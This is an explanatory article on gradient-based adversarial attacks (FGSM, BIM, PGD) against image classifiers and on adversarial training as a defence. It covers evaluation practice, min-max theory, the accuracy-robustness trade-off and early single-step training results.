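# How well adversarial training protects models against gradient-based attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD)

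## The attacks, the defence and how protection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then classified the panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reprints the picture and gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for the panda before the change and 99.3% for the gibbon after it.

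Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the network's gradient to compute the change to the input in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat the step many times. The main defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains the model on them. PGD also became the usual test of whether a defence works. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger attack but still describes PGD and its self-tuning variant, Auto-PGD, as almost the universal benchmark for robustness.

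### The gradient, the budget and the attacker's access

A classifier turns an input x into a probability for each possible class. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the model with weights θ does on input x when the true class is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

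Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, and changes the input to raise the loss. This gradient has one entry per input feature (per pixel and colour channel, for an image), giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature increased. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes all the entries in one pass.

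Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an input by setting a perturbation budget, ε, because otherwise the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Most work on FGSM, BIM and PGD measures the change by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single feature. With ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 can take any value from 92 to 108, and every other pixel can change by up to 8 at the same time. The allowed inputs form a box around the original, called the ℓ∞ ball. Attack code also keeps pixels inside their valid range, so a pixel of value 3 can fall only to 0.

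Setting a budget assumes that changes within it don't alter an image's true class. How large the budget can be depends on the data. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that people can often still read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset at ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

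The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute ∇ₓL directly. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and must either estimate a direction from many queries or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the resulting examples also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against a white-box attacker who also knows how the defence works. Robustness to such an attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

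### One step or many

FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the most damaging change in the box, because each feature would increase the loss as much as it could. The attack requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%.

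The loss of a deep network bends, though, and the gradient at the original input may point the wrong way a short distance off. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their BIM starts at the original input, x₀ = x, and continues with

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

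where Clip returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the box. They tested both methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets then added little until ε reached 32 on the 0–255 scale. BIM fooled the classifier more often at every ε below 48, with changes that left the picture intact.

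PGD has nearly the same rule. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π stands for projection, that is, moving a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ box, projecting and clipping are the same operation. What changes in their experiments is the starting point, which they draw at random from the box around the original input. The original papers also chose different step sizes and numbers of steps:

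| Attack | Start | Step size | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | original input | ε | 1 |
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | original input | 1 (pixels 0–255) | the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | random point in the box | 0.01 (ε = 0.3, pixels 0–1) | 40 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | random point in the box | 2 (ε = 8, pixels 0–255) | 7 in training, 20 in the hardest test |

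At ε = 8, the BIM formula gives 10 steps of 1, which can move a pixel slightly more than the 8 units from the centre of the box to its edge. Seven PGD steps of 2 can move it 14 units, which is also enough from the centre. But the box is 16 units wide, so if the random start is close to one edge, seven steps may not reach the opposite edge. Twenty steps of 2 can cross the whole box.

In principle, BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start, so Carlini and colleagues call them nearly identical and see little use in testing against both. In practice, the names are used inconsistently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit "the PGD-attack" to both Kurakin's group and Mądry's and let it start at either the original input or a random point. The attack library CleverHans has a single PGD class that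 becomes BIM when the user turns the random start off. In the Captum library, the random start is off by default, so its "PGD" is BIM unless the user turns it on. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, implement BIM as PGD without a random start, but their text names projection as the main difference, although both methods use it. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) prints the BIM rule with a step of ε instead of a smaller α, which lets a pixel move from its original value to the edge of the allowed range in one step. Readers should check the settings before treating BIM and PGD results as two independent tests.

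### A linear model worked by hand

The score of a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one can compute the worst attack exactly. For example, a model with three input features and weights (2, −1, 0.5) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. It predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the model predicts class A, which we assume is correct.

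An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants the score down. The loss rises when the first feature falls, when the second grows and when the third falls, so FGSM moves the input to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The new score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.05 = −0.05, and the model now says B. The score has shifted by

0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35

which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No attack within the budget can do more. Each feature can move by at most 0.1, so it can change the score by at most 0.1 times the size of its weight, and FGSM already takes that maximum from all three at once. BIM with a step of 0.05 arrives at the same corner of the box after two steps. PGD gets there from any random start in at most four. An input that scores 0.4 is safe from all of them, and from any attack yet to come, at this budget.

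Goodfellow and colleagues used the same algebra to explain why changes too small to see can shift a model's score so much. Each feature can change by at most ε, but the effects add up, so the total shift can grow with the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If their weights had the same average size as the three above, an ε of 0.1 would shift the score by about 358 instead of 0.35. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

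In a deep network, the gradient at the starting point does not reliably give the best direction for an attack, so an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Testing therefore provides evidence of a deep network's robustness rather than the proof it gave for the linear model.

### The training loop

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the learning procedure. In outline, it runs as follows.

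1. Draw a small batch of training examples with their true labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each example, with one gradient step (single-step training) or several (multi-step training).
3. Compute the model's loss on the attacked examples, still with the original labels.
4. Update the weights so that this loss falls.
5. Draw the next batch and attack the model as it now stands, and go on through the data for as many rounds as training takes.

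Step 2 raises the loss and step 4 lowers it, so theorists describe the procedure as a min-max problem. Versions differ in which examples they include in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight to clean examples and half to FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example with its PGD version and drew a new random start each time the example was used, so the network rarely trained on the same perturbation twice. Both versions take more computing time than ordinary training, which needs one gradient computation per update. FGSM training needs two, and training on seven-step PGD needs eight.

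Adversarial training has to generate its adversarial examples against the current model. Goodfellow and colleagues already stressed that they continually updated their examples as the weights changed. Many applied studies use the term for a procedure that needs less computation, in which they compute a batch of adversarial examples once, add it to the training data and retrain. The common description of the defence, augmenting the training data with adversarial examples, covers both procedures, and Nicolae and colleagues use it too.

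The two give very different protection, as the linear model shows. For the weights (2, −1, 0.5), the stored perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). Suppose retraining on such examples moves the weights to (1, 1, 0.5). The stored perturbation now lowers the score by only 0.05, so the model appears protected. But a fresh perturbation computed from the signs of the new weights, (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), lowers the score by 0.25.

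*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) measured this gap on logistic regression. It compared a loop-trained model, whose training attacks were regenerated against it as it learned, with a fixed-batch model, trained on clean data plus ten PGD copies made beforehand against an ordinary model with frozen weights. Each model was then tested on new attacks made against it. At ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded 15.4% of the time against the fixed-batch model and 0.8% of the time against the loop-trained model; at ε = 0.2, it succeeded 32.2% and 1.6% of the time. The fixed-batch model was also about four points less accurate with no attack. Its figures are averages, and the individual runs were not available for a paired comparison. However, the loop-trained model's results varied by only a fraction of a point between runs, so a gap of 30 points does not depend on that comparison.

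In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), a retrained network resisted 90% of the adversarial examples it had trained on, but new ones were still easy to make. The study concludes that adversarial training is "a never-ending defense". That conclusion fits training on a fixed batch of examples, which is what the study tested, but is little guide to training that keeps generating new ones. *A Simple Structure For Building A Robust Model* (2022) describes an intermediate design, which computes adversarial versions of every training image under several attacks, stores them before training starts, and draws among them at random. This saves time and adds variety, but the stored examples are not adapted to the model's weights as they change during training.

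### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If the attack may leave an input unchanged, any input the model already gets wrong counts against both measures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Some papers report attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, but they don't all calculate it the same way. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% when counted only over the images the model originally classified correctly, and 55% when every wrong answer under attack is counted over all 100 images.

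The aim is to measure the share of inputs for which no perturbation in the box causes an error. A test gives only an upper bound on this share, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Mądry and colleagues show how much the result for a single model can vary with the attack. Their adversarially trained MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, has an accuracy of 98.8% on clean inputs, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Only the last result is close to the network's worst-case accuracy, which may be lower still.

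In SecML-Torch's software tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*, the user applies these repeated starts, or restarts, by running PGD several times from different random points and keeping the strongest result for each input. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly in every run. Averaging accuracy across the runs would overstate the model's robustness. If two runs each fool the model on a different half of the inputs, its robust accuracy is zero, but the average is 50%.

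FGSM alone is a poor test of a defence. Goodfellow's group designed it to show how linear neural networks are, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test, partly because a defence can pass it by masking gradients, which makes them uninformative but leaves adversarial examples in place. Many researchers now use AutoAttack as a common standard. Croce and Hein built it from four complementary attacks that need no tuning by the user.

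### What a result has to state

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Readers also need the clean accuracy and the attack settings to interpret a measured robust accuracy.

- The attack, the model it used for its gradients, and the code that ran it. An attack on the defended model itself is a much harder test than examples carried over from another model.
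- The budget ε and the norm. A single ε can also mislead, since two defences may change places at another value; a curve of accuracy against ε avoids this.
- The number of steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling it as a check. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished.
- The step size. Ten steps of 0.001 from the original input cannot move a feature by more than 0.01, so with ε = 0.03 the attack leaves two thirds of its budget unused.
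- The number of restarts, and whether the first run begins at the original input or at a random point.
- The scaling of the data. An ε of 8 on pixels from 0 to 255 equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on pixels from 0 to 1.

Scaling often comes last in such a list, but it causes trouble more often than that suggests. Many pipelines subtract the mean from each feature and divide by its standard deviation, so ε is then measured in standard deviations. If the raw pixels run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.03 applied after this rescaling allows a raw change of only 0.0075 (about 2/255), a quarter of the change it allows on unscaled pixels. In tabular data such as network traffic or medical records, each column has its own unit, so an ε is meaningless unless the scaling is also given.

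Measured robustness also depends on which implementation of an attack is used. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attack implementations against nine networks and scored how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They report that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A defence would have looked far more robust if tested with the weaker version.

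## What theory says about training on attacks

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

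The objective doesn't depend on any particular attack. A classifier makes an error only if some wrong class gets at least as much probability as the true one. The true class then has at most 50%, and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the largest loss in the box around an input is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation of that input causes an error. If the average of these largest losses, ρ(θ), is 0.07, an attacker can cause errors on at most about 10% of inputs, because each of those inputs adds at least 0.69 to the total.

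This guarantee requires finding the true maximum of the loss inside the box, and a deep network's loss can have many peaks there. To see how much the peaks differ, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They did not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

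An attack that finds the true maximum of the loss can still miss an error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with 40% and two wrong classes with 30% each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the true class 45% and one wrong class 55%, which is an error with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, which is harmless. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue for abandoning the zero-sum form, in which the attacker maximises the same quantity that training minimises.

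### Danskin's theorem

The training loop computes the weight update with the perturbation held fixed. Yet the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it shifts as soon as they change. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, explains why the update can ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the largest value of g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains it, and g is smooth enough in θ, then

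∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

In an example with one weight θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, let the loss be g = θδ − δ²/2. For θ between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its slope with respect to θ is θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the worst perturbation. The two slopes agree because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so a small shift in δ has no first-order effect on the loss.

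An attack that misses the peak gives the wrong slope. At θ = 0.6 the correct slope is 0.6, and training should lower θ. An attack that stops at δ = 0.1 gives a slope of 0.1, which has the right sign but is too small. An attack that ends at δ = −0.2 gives a slope of −0.2, so the update raises θ and increases the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of such misleading updates and notes that practitioners usually stop the attack before it converges.

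Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima of the loss. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum for an attacker confined to the region around it, so the training update still makes progress against that attacker. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly says that the theorem "does not strictly apply" but that the method works well in practice against the type of perturbation used in training.

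Another problem is that when two perturbations tie for worst, a step that lowers the loss under one can raise it under the other. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to two weights is (2, 1) under perturbation A and (−2, 1) under perturbation B. A step of 0.1 against A's gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under A falls by 0.5, but the loss under B, and therefore the worst-case loss, rises by 0.3. Changing the weights by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

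Mądry and colleagues overlooked this case when they stated as a corollary that stepping against any nonzero gradient at a worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. They proved that a step along the gradient raises it and inferred that the opposite step lowers it, but when perturbations tie for the worst case, both steps can raise it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample that holds at any learning rate. The correct direction depends on all the tied perturbations, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, and one can find it by combining their gradients.

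It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the corrected theorem, and on CIFAR-10 networks trained with it gained robustness faster at first than those trained with PGD. But PGD training still gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both common components, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem is therefore a reason to try adversarial training, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

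### One step on a curved loss

FGSM solves the inner problem exactly when the loss is linear, as in the three-feature model. On a curved loss it can do worse than no attack at all. Consider

L(d) = d − 2d²

where d is a perturbation between −1 and 1 and L is the change in loss compared with the unaltered input. The slope is 1 − 4d. At d = 0 it equals 1, so FGSM jumps to d = 1, where L = −1. The model does better on this "adversarial" input than on the original.

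An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 goes to d = 0.1, where L = 0.08, and then to d = 0.2, where L = 0.12. The slope there is still positive, so the attack moves on to d = 0.3. L is also 0.12 there, but the slope is negative, so the attack steps back to d = 0.2. It keeps alternating between these two points, where L is just below its maximum of 0.125 at d = 0.25.

How badly FGSM fails depends on the budget:

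| Budget ε | L where FGSM lands | Largest L within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.125 |

Mądry and colleagues saw the same dependence in real networks. When ε was small, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same examples as PGD.

The example also shows how one could fix the single step. On a quadratic curve, the best step length is the slope divided by the curvature, here 1/4. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to adjust the step size during training. It compares the input gradients before and after the attack (1 and −3 in the example) and shortens the step when they disagree. Training already computes nearly all of this, so the adjustment adds almost no overhead.

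Training on FGSM examples can make the curvature worse, because it minimises the loss at the point where FGSM lands instead of at the true maximum. At ε = 1, a straight loss, L(d) = 0.05d, is safer than the curved loss above, since its maximum is 0.05 instead of 0.125. But FGSM training uses only the loss at d = 1, which is 0.05 for the straight loss and −1 for the curved one, so it favours the curved loss.

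Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call this outcome a degenerate minimum, in which the model weakens the attack instead of learning to withstand strong ones. They tested for it in Inception v3, an image classifier, by measuring the loss from a one-step attack as a share of the loss from an iterative one. The share was 19% for the ordinary network and 7% for a version trained on one-step attacks. The trained version also had larger gradients, which rules out the explanation that its loss had become flat. Their remedy takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed models, because the trained model cannot weaken those attacks by making its own loss more curved. Teymourian and colleagues link the same kind of curvature to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

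PGD is harder to mislead in this way because it recomputes the gradient at each step. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training can make the loss much less curved around the data. Simple attacks on the resulting models do almost as well as attacks with many steps.

### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on clean inputs only when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. With more data, adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary ones, even though the difficult examples added in training might be expected to help. They also constructed a classification problem in which some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for a robust model.

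Each input in this problem has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. When η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as the label about 99.9% of the time.

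An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label, and their average then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly changes it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

On this problem, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. On 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is misleading and the weak features point to the true label. A classifier with at most 1% error overall can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. On the other 95% of inputs, the strong feature is correct, but an attacker can reverse the weak ones so that the input looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier usually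 follows the weak features here too, so it is right on at most a fifth of these inputs, which gives the 19% limit. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

This argument applies to every classifier and any amount of training data. It also supports adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training finds the robust solution.

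Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two goals with an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary because they lie within ε of it. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker can flip 45 of those, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 45%, and their sum, the robust error, is 55%.

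The TRADES training method penalises two kinds of error separately. One loss term compares the prediction on the clean input with the true label. The other compares the predictions on the clean and attacked inputs, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms.

If any two inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives every point the class of the nearest possible input has zero natural and robust error, so the identity alone does not imply a conflict. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error but 100% robust error, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% of each. However, a shift of ε in this example can change the true label, which a perturbation budget is supposed to prevent.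 The example of Tsipras and colleagues is more persuasive because the strong feature still predicts the label after the attack.

### When the conflict is avoidable

Some researchers attribute the problem to the model rather than the data. Mądry and colleagues note that a straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, so a robust boundary has to bend. In their experiments, small networks trained on PGD examples sometimes learned to predict only one class, and larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. Nakkiran proposed on similar grounds that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy.

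Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a version of this for classifiers whose decision boundary can take any shape. The distance between the boundary that is best under attack and the one that is best on clean data is at most a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Both results assume that the more likely class becomes clearly more likely away from the boundary.

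They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two findings are compatible, because a boundary that moves only a little can still pass over many inputs. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the class averages of each weak feature are only 2η apart, which is exactly the most the attacker can shift each feature.

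The new bound is also hard to apply to images. Its constant grows with the number of features, and the version for finite data needs between ε^(−1.5d) and ε^(−3d) training examples for d features. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10^15 examples.

Whether a conflict arises can depend on how the noise varies between features. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studies two classes with bell-shaped distributions and an attacker with a limit on the perturbation's total (Euclidean) length. If the noise in different features is independent, the best weight for a feature with class mean μ and variance v is μ/v on clean data and μ/(v + τ) under attack, where τ grows with the attacker's limit.

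Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The best weights for clean data are 1 and 10. For an attack of length 0.51, τ is 1 and the best weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. The accuracies work out as follows:

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data (1 and 10) | 92% | 1% |
| Best under attack (0.5 and 0.1) | 85% | 69% |

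If the variances were equal, τ would shrink both weights by the same factor. This would leave every prediction unchanged, so the same classifier would be best in both cases. When the variances differ, the conflict can remain even with unlimited data. Kumano proves this for simplified transformers that learn each new task from examples in their prompt.

A weaker definition of robustness can also ease the conflict with accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes probabilistic robustness, which allows a small proportion of the perturbations in the box to change the prediction. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, random shifts of up to 0.06 in each weak feature almost cancel when the features are averaged. The classifier that uses only weak features would therefore keep its 99.9% accuracy and count as robust. FGSM would still defeat it, because gradient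 attacks search for the rare perturbations that this definition ignores.

### Robust learning needs more data

Even when a robust classifier exists, there may be too little data to learn it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two bell-shaped classes with d features. In their setting, one training example is enough for a clean error below 1%, but for a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly as √d, whatever the algorithm.

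The formula for attacks on linear models shows why. In a simple case, the data has 10,000 features, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 5. The model's weights are a single training example multiplied by its label. A new input then scores about 10,000 in favour of its true class, give or take 2,500, so errors are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 4.1. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 × 10,000 × 4.1, or about 20,000, and nearly always succeeds.

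Averaging 25 examples removes most of the noise and lowers the average absolute weight to about 1.2. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier withstands it. The extra data hardly affect clean accuracy, because random noise in the weights cancels over a clean input, but they matter under attack because the attacker chooses the sign of each change to the input so that the effects add up.

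The size of this gap depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which helps explain why defences do so well on that dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network did something similar to rounding. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which thresholded the image. Pixels in colour photographs are not nearly all black or white, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will work on them.

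Later work by Kumano finds the same gap for examples given in a prompt, where ordinary prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues show in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* that for linear classifiers trained on scarce data, the choice of penalty on the weights matters more as the perturbations grow. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that for some visible perturbations, adversarial training lowers robust accuracy when the dataset is small, although it helps when there is enough data.

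### Why surviving PGD is not a proof

Even with these results, a failed attack does not prove that no attack can succeed. Suppose the curve d − 2d² also had a narrow peak of height 3 between d = −0.81 and d = −0.80. PGD with steps of 0.1 would almost always miss it and settle near d = 0.25, and taking more steps from there would not help. Mądry and colleagues found peaks of similar height, which makes such a case seem unlikely for their networks but cannot rule it out.

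Certified defences can prove, for some inputs, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the worst-case calculation for the three-feature linear model was a simple one. For a deep network, one approach is to calculate an upper limit on how far the scores can move and certify the input if that limit is too small to change the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, since a loose limit leaves some inputs uncertified even though no attack can succeed on them. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. If PGD leaves 55 of 100 inputs correctly classified and 30 of those are certified, the true number is between 30 and 55.

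## Experiments with single-step training

In the earliest experiments on adversarial training, researchers used FGSM both to train networks and to test them, and the defence worked well on that test. The same networks then failed against attacks with more steps. Later researchers have tried to make single-step training protect against these attacks too, while keeping the amount of computation low.

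### Early results on MNIST and ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST against FGSM at ε = 0.25. A network of the same kind with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. They also trained two control networks on inputs with random noise of the same maximum size, which still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples.

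FGSM examples computed on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This hinted at a problem, because an attacker who uses the target's own gradients should succeed more often than one who uses another network's.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet and the much larger Inception v3 network. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. Their main network trained on a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards a wrong class:

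x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class that the network considers least likely. The minus sign lowers the loss for that class, so the network becomes more confident in it. At ε = 16 the accuracies were as follows (the two iterative rows come from a slightly earlier point in training):

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
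| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The adversarially trained network lost less than four percentage points of accuracy under one-step attacks, but under BIM it did slightly worse than an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that networks trained with plain FGSM resisted FGSM but failed under PGD.

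### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary FGSM examples. It classified images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8 more accurately (88.7%) than clean images (76.6%).

Label leaking can occur because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In the linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5), FGSM adds (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) to every input of class A and (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) to every input of class B. A network that learns to recognise these two patterns can identify the class without using the rest of the input.

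Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker may leave an input unchanged. FGSM always takes its full step, so accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed clean accuracy. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies both the clean and FGSM versions correctly would have prevented this, but it would still have missed the network's weakness to other attacks.

The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the least likely class, which doesn't require the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. They advised against testing with true-label FGSM and suggested using the class the network predicts instead. They found that the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice among the errors the attack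 caused.

### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues saw one reason for optimism despite the failure under BIM, which was that iterative examples seldom fooled other networks. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16, 56% also fooled a second trained from a different starting point, compared with 13% for BIM towards the least likely class. A black-box attacker would therefore have to rely on one-step examples, which the adversarially trained network seemed to resist.

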